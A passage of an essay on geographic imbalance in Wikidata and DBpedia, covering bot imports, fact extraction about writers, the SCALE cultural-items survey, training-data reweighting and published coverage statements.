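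TU Dresden's *Wikidata World Maps June 2015* (2015) similarly cautions that item counts do not reflect quality, because some Wikipedias contain many very short, automatically created articles. It suggests counting words per location instead. Farda-Sarbas (2024) proposes measuring a knowledge base's diversity by variety, balance and disparity, which are roughly how many kinds of content it has, how evenly they are spread and how much they differ. A representation ratio measures only the balance between places.

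Imports can also inflate a count by adding duplicates. In *How should we deal with a feature that was double-mapped*, a discussion on OpenStreetMap's forum, contributors describe two Wikidata entries for Red Hook Park in New York. English Wikipedia used the park's common name, and the US government's list of place names used its official one. Wikidata counted the park twice until somebody merged the entries. *Assessment of the Accuracy of GeoNames Gazetteer Data* points out that GeoNames combines sources of differing quality, scope, resolution and age, so an import from it brings in those differences.

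As with the Waray Wikipedia, mass-produced articles did not bring a community to the Cebuano edition. Phiddian (2025) reports in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot* that Lsjbot had added about 4 million geographical articles to it by 2025, but that it received only tens of thousands of page views a month from the Philippines. Sverker Johansson retired the bot partly because of this low readership. The bot was not the only cause, since the Tagalog edition had only about 2 million local views.

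The imported articles were useful for research. A team that included Heather Ford compared them with English Wikipedia's coverage of Australia and found that the English articles focused more on cities and less on natural features.

### Extracting facts about writers

A program can turn the prose of existing articles into triples. In *WikiBias*, Stranisci, Lai and colleagues tried this on articles about writers. They call writers "Transnational" if they were born in a former colony that has low human development or whose passport gives below-average access to other countries, or if they belong to an ethnic minority in a Western country. Cut-off dates are meant to exclude people of European parentage born under colonial rule.

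The program looks for a sentence in a writer's English Wikipedia article that contains both a biographical event, such as "married" or "published", and the name of another person. It then matches the name to a Wikidata entry. The 105,951 writers in the study had 62,936 events linking them to other people in Wikidata before the program ran, and 2,552,225 afterward.

| Writers | Share of events before (%) | Share of events after (%) | Writers with any event before (%) | Writers with any event after (%) |
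|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 65.1 | 67.7 | 27 | 81 |
| Transnational men | 6.3 | 8.2 | 17 | 73 |
| Western women | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30 | 83 |
| Transnational women | 2.7 | 3.0 | 19 | 74 |

The Transnational share rose from 9.0 to 11.2 per cent of events, still below the group's 14 per cent share of the writers. Western men had about 1.7 times as many events per writer as Transnational men before the extraction and 1.5 times as many after it, but the absolute difference grew from less than one event per writer to more than eight. Western women's share fell by a fifth, so correcting for origin worsened the gender balance.

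Some of the gain went to people who were already well covered. After extraction, the two best-connected Transnational men were Salman Rushdie and John McCain, the American senator, who was born in the Panama Canal Zone. Stranisci and colleagues acknowledge that classifying people by birthplace gives the wrong result for some, such as Italo Calvino.

Hand checks of a sample found that 84.5 per cent of the extracted triples were correct. Some errors came from sentences in an article about a writer that referred to somebody else, such as a mention of another person's death in the article on Himanshi Shelat. An error rate of about 15 per cent is too high to add the triples to Wikidata unchecked, though people could use them as suggestions. The method also leaves out the 61 per cent of writers in Wikidata who have no English Wikipedia article.

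### Asking people what is missing

Surveys can find things that nobody has put online. In *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026) combined a survey with two cheaper methods to build SCALE, a collection of cultural items such as dishes, garments and festivals. They first extracted items for 29 countries from Wikidata. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro each country's list and asked for 30 more items, repeating this ten times. Finally, they asked people in nine countries, including Ghana, Indonesia and Germany, about food, clothing and festivals.

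The survey produced about 200 new items per topic for the countries it covered, which is direct evidence that Wikidata and a language model together miss things local people can easily name. The survey concentrated on topics other than landmarks and historical events because those two made up about 90 per cent of the data overall.

The checks on the generated items were lenient. Stepanyan and colleagues had people check only the 30 per cent of items with the lowest search popularity, and kept an item if one of three local raters accepted it. This rule protects regional customs that most of the country doesn't know, but it can also keep an item that two of the three raters thought was wrong. SCALE also assigns one language to each country, which fits Japan much better than India.

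They used the SCALE collection to examine how Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, both since superseded, answered questions that named no country, such as what dishes to recommend to a chef. American items appeared most often, and items from Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly appeared. They did not test whether giving a model the new items improves its answers. A Ghanaian dish missing from SCALE would go uncounted, so the measured gap depends partly on how complete each country's list is.

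### Reweighting in training

A model builder can reweight the triples without changing the knowledge base. If each country's triples have a weight of 1 divided by its representation ratio, every country has influence in proportion to its population. For DBpedia's population figures in 2018, France's ratio was 13 and Yemen's was 0.3, so one Yemeni figure would count as much as about 43 French ones, and any error in it would carry the same extra weight.

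Unequal weights also make results noisier. Survey statisticians measure the loss with

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Weighting Kronk's citizenship statements to match population, with the West as one group and everyone else as another, shrinks the effective sample to about 62 per cent of its original size. Weighting country by country would shrink it further.

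Ripoll and colleagues cite methods for removing bias from Wikidata embeddings, but their examples concern gender and other personal attributes. Radstok and colleagues' gender experiment, in which the models overshot the balanced data, suggests that builders should check the output with a regionally balanced test. Reweighting the existing triples would not help with towns that have none.

### Publishing a coverage statement

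A coverage statement with each release of a knowledge base would give the number of entities and facts per country, the baseline for any ratio, the share of entries with no country, and the main bulk imports. A statement for DBpedia's June 2025 release would have shown which countries lost entities.

Auditing for geographic imbalance takes little computing time. Kronk's audit of 6.5 million people took about eight minutes on a single computer. *The Wikipedia Diversity Observatory* (2021) already provides something similar for Wikipedia, with dashboards on content gaps in more than 300 language editions.

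Publishing a statement of the imbalance is the most sensible first step because it does not require agreement on the right balance, though it adds no facts and its effect on developers' choices is unknown. The statement should include several measures, since campaigners could improve a single ratio with one import. Counts of facts beyond type and coordinates, and of facts with an independent source, would be harder to inflate.

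### Who should decide

Editors say they care about balance but do not reliably produce it. Houtti and colleagues describe an earlier study in which editors considered geographical balance essential when choosing priority articles, yet made unbalanced lists. One editor was surprised that the article on menstruation was missing, and admitted that, being male, they would not have thought to add it either.

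Local people are better at noticing what is missing, but they do not always agree. Josh Lim, who edits other Philippine-language Wikipedias, told Phiddian it was embarrassing that an early Cebuano edition consisted mostly of bot-written articles on French communes. The Philippine Wikimedia community strongly opposed a 2018 proposal to delete the whole edition. Lim does not want Wikipedians to reject automation outright, and he thinks Johansson meant well.

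Outsiders can still do useful work. Wikimedia Australia's *Coordinate Me 2026* (2026) announced a month-long contest, open to people anywhere, to add or correct coordinates in Wikidata. Checking a cave's position depends more on a good map than on local knowledge. The organisers' choice of countries matters more than where contributors live, and one of their focus countries was Australia, which DBpedia already covers well for its population.

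Maintainers and model builders have more power than either group, because they control what everyone else downloads or uses. A builder who reweights a private training set affects millions of people without public discussion, so the builder should publish the weights applied to the data. Maintainers should label every import with its source and date so editors can undo it.

Developers can choose the baseline that suits their tool, but people who know a place should be able to challenge the facts that outsiders import about it, using evidence that others can check. If they dispute a government's name for a village, Wikidata can store both names with their sources.
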